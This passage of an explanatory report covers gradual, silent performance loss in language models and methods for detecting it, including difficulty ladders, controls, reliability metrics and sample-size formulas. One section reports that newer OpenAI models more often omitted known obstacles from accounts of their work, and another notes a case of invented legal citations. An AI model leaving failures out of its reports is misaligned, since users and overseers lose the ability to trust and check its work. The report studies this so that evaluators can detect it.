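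Only incidents that became public were included, so failures that nobody discovered are missing and severe ones are overrepresented. Bajaj acknowledges the bias towards severe incidents and thinks that evaluation failures in particular are undercounted. The sources also include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, conventional accounting software from 1999 that has little in common with a language model.

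Bajaj also labelled the incidents alone. A second expert classified 20 of them by kind of failure and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but this doesn't show that two people would agree on which incidents were silent.

The word "silent" is also broader here than in the definition of a silent error. Bajaj applies it to a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 that developers noticed and discussed on forums about a week after it began. Anthropic's incidents might count too, even though many users could see that something was wrong. Many silent failures are also not gradual. In another of Bajaj's examples, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, an error that can occur without any decline in accuracy over a long task.

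The study gives some evidence that ordinary monitoring catches only certain kinds of failure. None of the four infrastructure failures were silent, as expected, since a crashed server sets off an alarm. Bajaj also cites a study of AI agents by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while output variety fell by a factor of 6.5. Pandey found that no standard metric detected more than two of the seven kinds of failure studied.

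But Bajaj did not count how many dedicated evaluations each kind of failure had. The 53% figure could mean that developers neglected the silent failures, or that they tested for them thoroughly and still missed some.

### Models that leave out what went wrong

Whether a user notices a failure can depend on what the model reports about its own work. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five files and one is missing. If the model summarises the other four without mentioning the missing file, the user may not realise that the summary is incomplete.

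OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, though they performed about as well on most alignment evaluations, according to the system card in which OpenAI published its safety tests (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Yet both models get better results on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

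This comparison is between models, not between short and long tasks, so it isn't evidence of gradual loss. It does show that a newer model can be better at the work but worse at reporting problems. If people rely on models to report errors, a larger share of the remaining ones could go unnoticed.

The finding also counts against a strong version of the neglect hypothesis, because OpenAI seems to have had a dedicated evaluation for a quiet failure before the November result. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and so does its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which came out on 7 October.

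### The case for "ordinary limitation"

There are good reasons to doubt that gradual loss is neglected. Researchers have built dedicated tests for running totals, flip-flop strings, conversations, plans and edited documents. The paper on conversations won a best paper award at a major conference, which suggests the field rewards this work. Outside AI, hurricane forecasters have a special score for storms that strengthen rapidly.

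Companies also build such tests. Brodsky's *Beyond the leaderboard* describes IBM's MTRAG, which tests whether a model can answer questions from documents over a long conversation, including some questions that have no answer. Amazon's SWE-PolyBench gives coding agents tasks in four programming languages. The agents' performance dropped sharply outside Python, especially when a task required changes to several files. Brodsky's article appeared in IBM's magazine, so it is not a neutral assessment of IBM's benchmark, but it shows that companies test more than short, isolated questions.

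A second argument is that models tend to become more reliable as they become more capable, so reliability may not need many tests of its own. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from classifying film reviews to graduate-level science. Every model answered each question in 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions and two randomness settings. The researchers counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers matched.

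Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the questions. If errors had occurred independently across versions, only 33% to 54% of the questions would have had matching answers. The errors must therefore have been concentrated on a small number of difficult questions. The researchers conclude that separate efforts to measure and improve robustness may deserve less emphasis.

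This is encouraging for anyone worried that a small change of wording will break a model. It is much weaker evidence about gradual loss, because the researchers never made the tasks longer. All the questions were classification tasks with short answers, and none of the models were closed. The researchers also counted a model as robust if it gave the same wrong answer 24 times.

Even within the experiment, accuracy did not always predict robustness. The open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was robust on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on more complex work and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

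Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that very high performance on an evaluation indicates consistency *on that task*. For gradual loss, it is hard to decide what counts as the same task. A model can add two numbers almost perfectly and still lose track of a running total within 15 turns, so an evaluation that includes only single additions gives little information about the longer procedure.

The third argument is that newer models and tools often remove the loss. GPT-4 failed most of the short Blocksworld problems, but o1-preview solved nearly all of them. A search tool similarly improved results on permutation puzzles. When the next model or a simple tool is likely to solve a problem, a developer can reasonably call it an ordinary limitation and spend the testing budget on something more dangerous.

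But progress can also move a decline to longer tasks instead of eliminating it. For example, o1-preview failed most of the larger Blocksworld problems. Users who give better models longer tasks may keep running into the decline. Tools don't always help either. Basic ones made GPT models slightly worse at preserving documents.

"Ordinary limitation" seems the right label when users know about the loss and can easily work around it. For example, someone who needs to multiply two 12-digit numbers can use a calculator. The label is less suitable for a model that changes a few amounts in a long ledger. It can describe the cause accurately but still give a false impression of the risk, because users can't work around errors they don't know about.

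Nobody can count undetected losses, which weakens both sides of the argument over whether gradual loss is neglected. People who think it is neglected can't show that there are many such losses. Sceptics can list the existing tests, but they can't tell from that list how many losses remain untested.

### A study that would settle it

A fair comparison would look at failures that do similar damage but differ in visibility, then count the tests written for each. The study could proceed as follows:

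1. Researchers take a random sample of real tasks from several AI services and have experts or exact checkers grade the results. This avoids relying on failures that reached the news.
2. They group the errors into types, such as "altered figures in long documents". For each type, they record whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly and whether users get any sign of the error.
3. They estimate the yearly cost of each type, which is its frequency multiplied by the average damage. Costs to users and costs to the developer need separate estimates, because a silent error can be expensive for users while costing the developer nothing.
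4. Other researchers, who haven't seen the cost estimates, count the dedicated evaluations for each type, using a definition fixed in advance. They include companies' internal tests where possible.
5. They record whether each test came before or after the first report of the failure. Otherwise, a benchmark that discovered a loss would look like a response to it.

A simple statistical model could then separate the effects:

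log *E* = *a* + *b* × gradual + *c* × silent + *d* × log *C*

Here *E* is the expected number of tests for a type of failure and *C* is its cost. "Gradual" and "silent" are each 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The neglect hypothesis predicts that *e*ᵇ is below 1. If it were 0.5, gradual failures would get half as many tests as sudden ones with the same cost and visibility. If *e*ᵇ were close to 1 and *e*ᶜ were well below 1, silent failures would be the neglected ones, whether they were gradual or sudden. The researchers should also include whether an exact checker exists, since that may affect the number of tests more than whether the failure is gradual or silent.

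A moderate sample could be enough. Suppose sudden failures get four tests each on average and gradual ones get two. If the counts varied only by chance, a study with about 13 types of each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real counts would probably vary much more, because a few famous failures attract dozens of tests. If the variance were five times as large, the study would need more than 60 types of each for the same chance.

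Researchers could also search for failures in two independent ways and use the overlap to estimate how many they had missed. Suppose one team finds 30 types of failure by grading random outputs, another finds 20 by interviewing users, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's types, so its 20 are probably about a third of all types, which puts the total at about 60. The teams found 40 between them, so about 20 were missed by both. This estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to miss the errors that are hardest to find.

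## How to detect gradual loss in reasoning, planning and science

Anyone with access to a model can check it for one suspected performance loss. The basic method is to make a task harder in one respect, keep everything else the same, and measure how accuracy changes.

### Building a ladder with controls

Suppose a ball sits under one of five cups. A prompt lists a series of swaps between cups, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. An evaluator who suspects that the model loses track of the ball could proceed as follows:

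1. Predict which property of the task should hurt, and write the prediction down before running anything. Here it is the number of swaps, because each swap acts on the result of the one before.
2. Build a *difficulty ladder*, a set of items alike in content that increase in one controlled property. The rungs could be 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 swaps.
3. Add control items with the same total work but little serial depth. For 80 swaps, the control describes 20 separate tables with four swaps each, and asks at how many tables the ball ends up under the middle cup.
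4. Score every answer with an *exact checker*, a program or procedure that decides whether an output is right without relying on how it looks. A short program can replay the swaps.
5. Run each item several times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently.
6. Report the accuracy at every rung, and report the worst runs beside the average.

If the starting positions are random, a good guesser would be right about one time in five on either version. A drop in accuracy on the serial items alone would suggest that dependent steps are the problem. If accuracy fell equally on both versions, that would point to the amount of text or work. The control isn't a perfect match because it also requires a count at the end. The evaluator can test that step separately by giving the model the 20 final positions and asking only for the count.

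A test's tasks and answer key also need to be checked for errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Without the faulty tasks, agents were more accurate and looked better at judging their own chances of success. An agent that is confident and right will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

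### A separate category for serial problems

In "The Serial Scaling Hypothesis," Liu and colleagues propose that benchmarks should put inherently serial problems in their own category. Scoring them separately could show whether a model improved because it can now do more steps in a row or because it does more work in parallel, which a single average can't show.

Two of their examples would make good ladders, or series of increasingly difficult tasks. Successive Rule 110 tasks would have more rows between the given row and the requested one, and successive moving-body tasks would require the model to predict further ahead. Their Sudoku example suggests a control that uses a set of easy puzzles in place of one hard puzzle.

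The category would be hard to define because individual items of an inherently serial problem can be easy. Benchmark designers would have to label each item by the number of dependent steps it needs under the best known method. They should also leave out problems that are hard mainly because they need a huge search.

Labelling existing benchmarks is less reliable than building a ladder of tasks with increasing serial depth. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorts benchmarks by serial depth to predict where written reasoning should help, but it describes its classification as heuristic. Item-by-item labels for the programming test HumanEval often indicated a different kind of serial task from the benchmark's overall label. Serial depth also varies within a benchmark. The school word problems in GSM8K take two to eight steps.

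It would be useful to predict from a model's design how far up the ladder it can get. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps such as chain of thought. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that calculates them for any neural network. But an upper limit only shows where a model must fail, and errors may start long before that.

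### Tests that generate their own items

The cup task is a synthetic procedural test, meaning a program can generate any number of new items and their exact answers. The simplest published example is probably in Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026). They gave more than 100 model variants a sequence such as "a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. Each model got 16 random lengths within a range. If its error stayed below 5%, it moved on to longer sequences. The researchers then narrowed down the length at which it failed.

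Every model failed far below the length of text it could accept. Models counted exactly up to a boundary and then jumped to round numbers, most often 500, even when the true count was far from that. This is a collapse, so a ladder can reveal either kind of failure. The adaptive search suits sharp boundaries best, because it takes few measurements at each length and could miss a slow rise in errors.

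Dai and Fan conclude that models imitate rule-following with a limited set of internal states. They have some evidence from inside Gemma 3 27B, where a signal that tracked the count lost its regular form at the same point that the answers became wrong. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can count, however, so the failure isn't a clean case of structural mismatch. It also doesn't look like a simple shortage of serial steps, because reasoning versions of the models often used several times as many tokens for little or no improvement.

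For several models, changing the letter or separator moved the boundary, although the task was the same. An evaluator should therefore present a ladder in at least two forms, because the result from one form may depend on how the prompt looks.

### Raising the pressure in steps

Factors other than length can also make a task harder. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) changed 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways. Six kept the answer the same: rewording, typing errors, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh made the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or object. Each kind of change had five levels, and 4,473 test items passed automatic checks.

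For most items, the level was based on how much the text changed, not on how much change the generator was asked to make. This is good practice for any ladder that a language model helps to write.

The study defines a model's *collapse point* as

CP = the lowest level *k* at which accuracy(*k*) < 0.8 × accuracy(0)

where level 0 is the original problem. GPT-4o mini reached this point at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of extra background, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never reached it for either. All four models in the study reached it under conflicting instructions. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the models objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. All four models are old by now, so the method is worth more than the scores.

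The name "collapse point" is misleading, though, because a steady decline also has one. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right drops below 80% of its one-step accuracy at 24 steps, without any sudden change. The five kinds of unanswerable problem differ in type rather than strength, so the order of the levels means little there. A collapse point is useful for comparing models, but the curve should appear beside it.

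### Measuring consistency, robustness and predictability

An average over repeated runs can hide whether a model fails on the same items every time or unpredictably on all of them. In their study of agents, published in February 2026 and later revised, Rabanser and colleagues measure this with *outcome consistency*:

*C* = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If it succeeds in three runs out of five, the task scores 0.04. (An earlier draft stated the formula incorrectly.) The score depends somewhat on the number of runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs but 0.1 over ten, because the share of successes varies more by chance when there are fewer runs.

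Consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the cost of the same task could vary widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more.

Consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that fails every time on the top rung of a difficulty ladder is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they nearly always failed them.

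*Robustness* is a ratio:

*R* = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1)

Dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate shows how much performance it keeps. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats, but they differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions. The same ratio would work for a series of increasingly long tasks, with the shortest as the normal condition.

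The third measure, *predictability*, is the most relevant to silent errors. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which also serves to grade weather forecasts:

*P* = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the confidence the agent reports after finishing, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks. It scores 0.67 if it always reports 90% confidence and 0.76 if it always reports 60%. Even with the higher score, its user still can't tell which results are wrong.

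Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured how often a success got a higher confidence score than a failure. Recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate. They had also become better at picking out their own failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, which involves web research and handling files. On GAIA, some of the newest models had got worse at this. A user deciding which results to check needs a model that can pick out its own failures.

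The researchers average the three scores but report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their results come from two benchmarks with one software setup each, so other agents may behave differently.

### Reporting how uneven a benchmark is

An evaluator with an existing benchmark and no ladder can at least measure how much accuracy varies within it. HARMONY, the evenness score that Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose, uses three formulas:

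*Kᵢ* = exp(−((*aᵢ* − μ)/*b*)²)

*pᵢ* = *wᵢKᵢ* / Σ *wⱼKⱼ*

HARMONY = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* / ln *k*

The benchmark has *k* groups of items. Group *i* contains a share *wᵢ* of the items, and the model's accuracy on it is *aᵢ*. The overall accuracy is μ, and *b*, which is based on the typical spread between groups, sets how big a difference counts as large. A group whose accuracy is far from μ gets a small *pᵢ*, which usually lowers the score. The maximum score is 1.

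In the earlier example of a 1,000-item benchmark, accuracy on the 50 items with long chains falls from 90% to 50%. If those 50 items form one group and the rest another, HARMONY falls from 0.29 to 0.08. It starts low because unequal group sizes also lower it. On a ladder with rungs of equal size, it would start at 1.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is so heavily weighted toward biology that it can hide a model's weakness in physics or geography. Performance tended to become more even with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families and less even in the Qwen and Llama families. A single HARMONY score can prompt a closer look at a model's results, but it doesn't show which group is weak.

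### How many items a test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a fall from 90% to 87%. By convention, a test should catch a real fall of that size 80% of the time (its *power*) and raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. If each version of the model gets its own random set of items, the number of items per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

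The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.87, the required sample size is about 1,770 per group.

Giving both versions the same items is more efficient because only the items on which they differ carry information. If a share *w* of the items get worse and a share *v* improve, then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*w* + *v* − (*w* − *v*)²] / (*w* − *v*)²

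If 7% of items get worse and 4% improve, about 950 items are enough to detect the net fall of 3 points. If only 4% get worse and 1% improve, the net fall is the same, but about 430 items are enough. For the same reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats the smallest detectable effect as a property of each comparison, not just of the number of items.

Pairing can detect small losses in real models. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves. In one case, storing some of a 70-billion-parameter model's intermediate results less precisely lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on some 20,000 items, and two of their three tests detected the drop. But some differences are harmless. When they reran the same 8-billion-parameter model, 1.3% of the item scores changed,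 though the average hardly moved.

Their three tests combine results across benchmarks in different ways. Pooling all the items works best when a loss affects everything a little. A test based on the largest single drop works best when the loss affects one part, such as the top rung of a ladder. If the evaluator tests five rungs separately, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 23%. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can correct for this.

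Testing long chains on their own takes far fewer items than including enough of them in a broader benchmark. If long-chain items make up 5% of the benchmark, an evaluator would need 19,000 items in total to include 950 of them.

Repeated runs make smaller losses detectable, but only down to a limit that depends on the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to about 6.6, so detecting smaller differences would require more questions.

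*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 36 programming tasks and repeated each 13 times, which gave 468 pairs of results for each model. Results on the same task were so similar that the 468 pairs gave only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the measure.

Items that share material cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual estimate. A ladder that stretches each story to five lengths also produces related items, so the analysis should treat each story as a cluster.

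### Finding the cause by changing one thing

A ladder shows that accuracy falls but not why. To find out, the evaluator can change one condition at a time and see whether accuracy recovers. The table lists the result to expect under each explanation.

| Change | Structural mismatch | Accumulated noise | Missing knowledge | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same work with little serial depth | Recovers | Little change | Little change | Little change |
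| More thinking | Recovers | Could help or hurt | Little change | Recovers |
| A tool that does single steps exactly | Partly recovers | Recovers | Little change | Partly recovers |
| A supplied plan and facts | Little change | Little change | Recovers | May help |
| Less irrelevant text | Little change | Often helps | Little change | May help |
| An architecture with more serial depth | Recovers | Little change | Little change | Little change |

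The second row shows the most important overlap. More thinking gives a model more serial steps, but it also makes up for low effort. To tell the two causes apart, the evaluator can check how much the model writes by default. If it stops early on long items with plenty of room left, and accuracy recovers when it is made to continue, low effort is the better explanation. If it fails only when it can't write intermediate steps, a mismatch is more likely.

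*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reads too much into one comparison. It cites a 6-billion-parameter model that scored 20.6% on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer, and it attributes the whole drop to the missing steps. Writing the steps may also have helped the model choose the right method, which has nothing to do with serial depth. It also cites Codex, an early programming model whose accuracy fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation, and treats this as a sign of limited depth. A constant, independent error rate would also lower accuracy by the same factor at every step.

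The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence on its own. Noise can make accuracy fall slowly or, under the threshold formula for accumulated errors, steeply. Missing knowledge should lower accuracy even on the shortest items, but it can look like gradual loss if longer items also need rarer facts.

Giving the model the information it might lack is a good way to rule out missing knowledge, as Sinha and colleagues did in the running-total task. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* did something similar with questions that require following several links through a database of facts. Each question came with a part of the database guaranteed to contain a correct route. The model, the agent software and the scoring stayed the same while the planning method changed, so the differences in accuracy must have come from the method.

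When a test lets the model use tools, a calculator that does one addition at a time is more informative than a program that solves the whole puzzle, because with the calculator the model still has to keep track of the steps.

Comparing architectures is hardest, since models that differ in depth usually differ in size and training too. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a measure of serial depth that evaluators can calculate before a model is trained. Among models with public weights, this measure closely follows the number of layers and has grown only slowly in recent years. If one generation of models does much better than the last without chain of thought, the cause is therefore probably something other than depth, such as better training. The cleanest test is to train small models that differ only in depth, though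 the results may not carry over to large ones.

Two causes can also act together. A supplied plan might help only if the model has room to carry it out, and extra room might help only if the model has a plan. Changing either one alone would then show no improvement. Testing all four combinations would reveal this, but requires twice as much testing as two combinations.

### Three example tests

The table outlines one test for each field. The numbers are starting points and should depend on how costly an error would be.

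| | Reasoning | Planning | Scientific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow a ball through cup swaps | Collect keys and open doors to reach a goal | Predict where 32 rolling balls end up |
| Ladder | 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 swaps on one table | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keys that each lie behind the previous key's door | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 collisions in a chain |
| Control | The same number of swaps over 20 tables | As many doors and moves, but with the keys in the open | As many collisions, but between separate pairs of balls |
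| Exact checker | A program that replays the swaps | A plan validator | A high-precision simulation |
| Investigate if | Accuracy is 7 points below the control on any rung | The same gap appears, or over 5% of impossible tasks get a full plan | The error is over twice that of a disturbed simulation |

The 7-point limit assumes 400 serial items and 400 controls on each of five rungs. If true accuracy is the same on both, and at least 85%, the whole test will raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If true accuracy is 90% on the controls and 80% on the serial items, the test will detect the gap on any single rung nearly 90% of the time.

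In the planning test, a conventional planning program should confirm that each item and its control need the same number of moves, since the serial plans might otherwise be longer. Some items should be impossible, for example because a key lies behind the door it opens, to check whether the model writes a full plan anyway.

In the scientific test, a learned model predicts the motion of balls through a chain of collisions. Each collision causes the next, so the model can't work out the last one without the earlier ones. Collisions also magnify small errors, so even a simulation with the right physics will drift after a slight disturbance. A rising error therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the wrong rule.

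To allow for this, the evaluator first measures the model's typical error after one collision. They then disturb the exact simulation by that amount after every collision and see how far it drifts. If the model does about as well as the disturbed simulation, its errors are probably ordinary noise. If it does much worse, it may be using a rule that works only for short chains, and the inductive-bias probe could then help show what it has learned. The ladder should stop where two simulations at different precision no longer agree, because there is no reliable answer beyond that.

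### Cost

The longest test items take the most time to run and are also where a loss is most likely to appear. In the cup test, the items with 320 swaps contain more swaps than all the other serial items together. Running time is a bigger problem with agents, since one attempt may take hours. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times with identical instructions and used five rewordings, then added faults and new data formats.

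An evaluator who only wants to know whether a new version is worse can save money by removing items whose scores never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some added randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of them got the same score every time. With such questions removed, the remaining ones still captured 86% to 89% of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model in two ways. However, a new fault may affect the items that used to be stable, so a full test is still worth running occasionally. The trimmed set also can't provide a meaningful accuracy curve.

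### Artificial tasks and contamination

People don't need language models to follow cups, so a poor score has no direct practical meaning. Synthetic tests can also turn out to measure general ability instead of a specific skill. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested how well models put mathematical expressions into words and recovered expressions from such descriptions. Models' recovery scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, so this half of the task ranks models almost the same way MMLU does. Scores for putting expressions into words had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.89 with standard benchmarks, so that half measured something partly different. Some of these correlations are based on as few as seven models.

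Even if a ladder doesn't change how models rank, it shows how long a task can get before a particular model becomes unreliable. To check whether that length applies to real work, the evaluator can build a second ladder from real material, such as a ledger with more and more linked entries. If accuracy falls at a similar number of dependent steps on both, the artificial ladder, which is easier to run, can serve as an early warning. Otherwise, only the realistic ladder is worth keeping for that purpose.

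Generating new items stops models from memorising the answers and agents from finding them online, but developers can still train a model on the same kind of puzzle. The model might then follow 320 cup swaps perfectly and still lose track of stock moving between warehouses. Keeping the generator private helps for a while. Testing the same procedure in an unfamiliar setting is a better safeguard, because a lower score there would show that the model had learned the puzzle and not the general skill.

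### Work without an exact checker

Some parts of a legal summary, a research plan or similar work have exact answers, even though no program can decide whether the whole is right. A reorganised ledger must have the same total, and a summary must not contain a date that is absent from the source. An evaluator can also plant a fact in a long report and check whether the conclusion changes as it should. If an edit can be undone, the evaluator can have the system make the edit and reverse it, then compare the result with the original.

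For the rest, experts have to grade a random sample of answers from every rung without knowing which model or version produced each one. Two experts should grade some of the same answers, since a decline smaller than their disagreement would be hard to interpret.

Language models can grade far more answers than experts can, but the evaluator has to compare their grades with the experts' separately on each rung, because the grading model may also become less accurate as documents get longer. If it misses more errors on the longest rungs, its scores could stay flat while the quality of the work declines.
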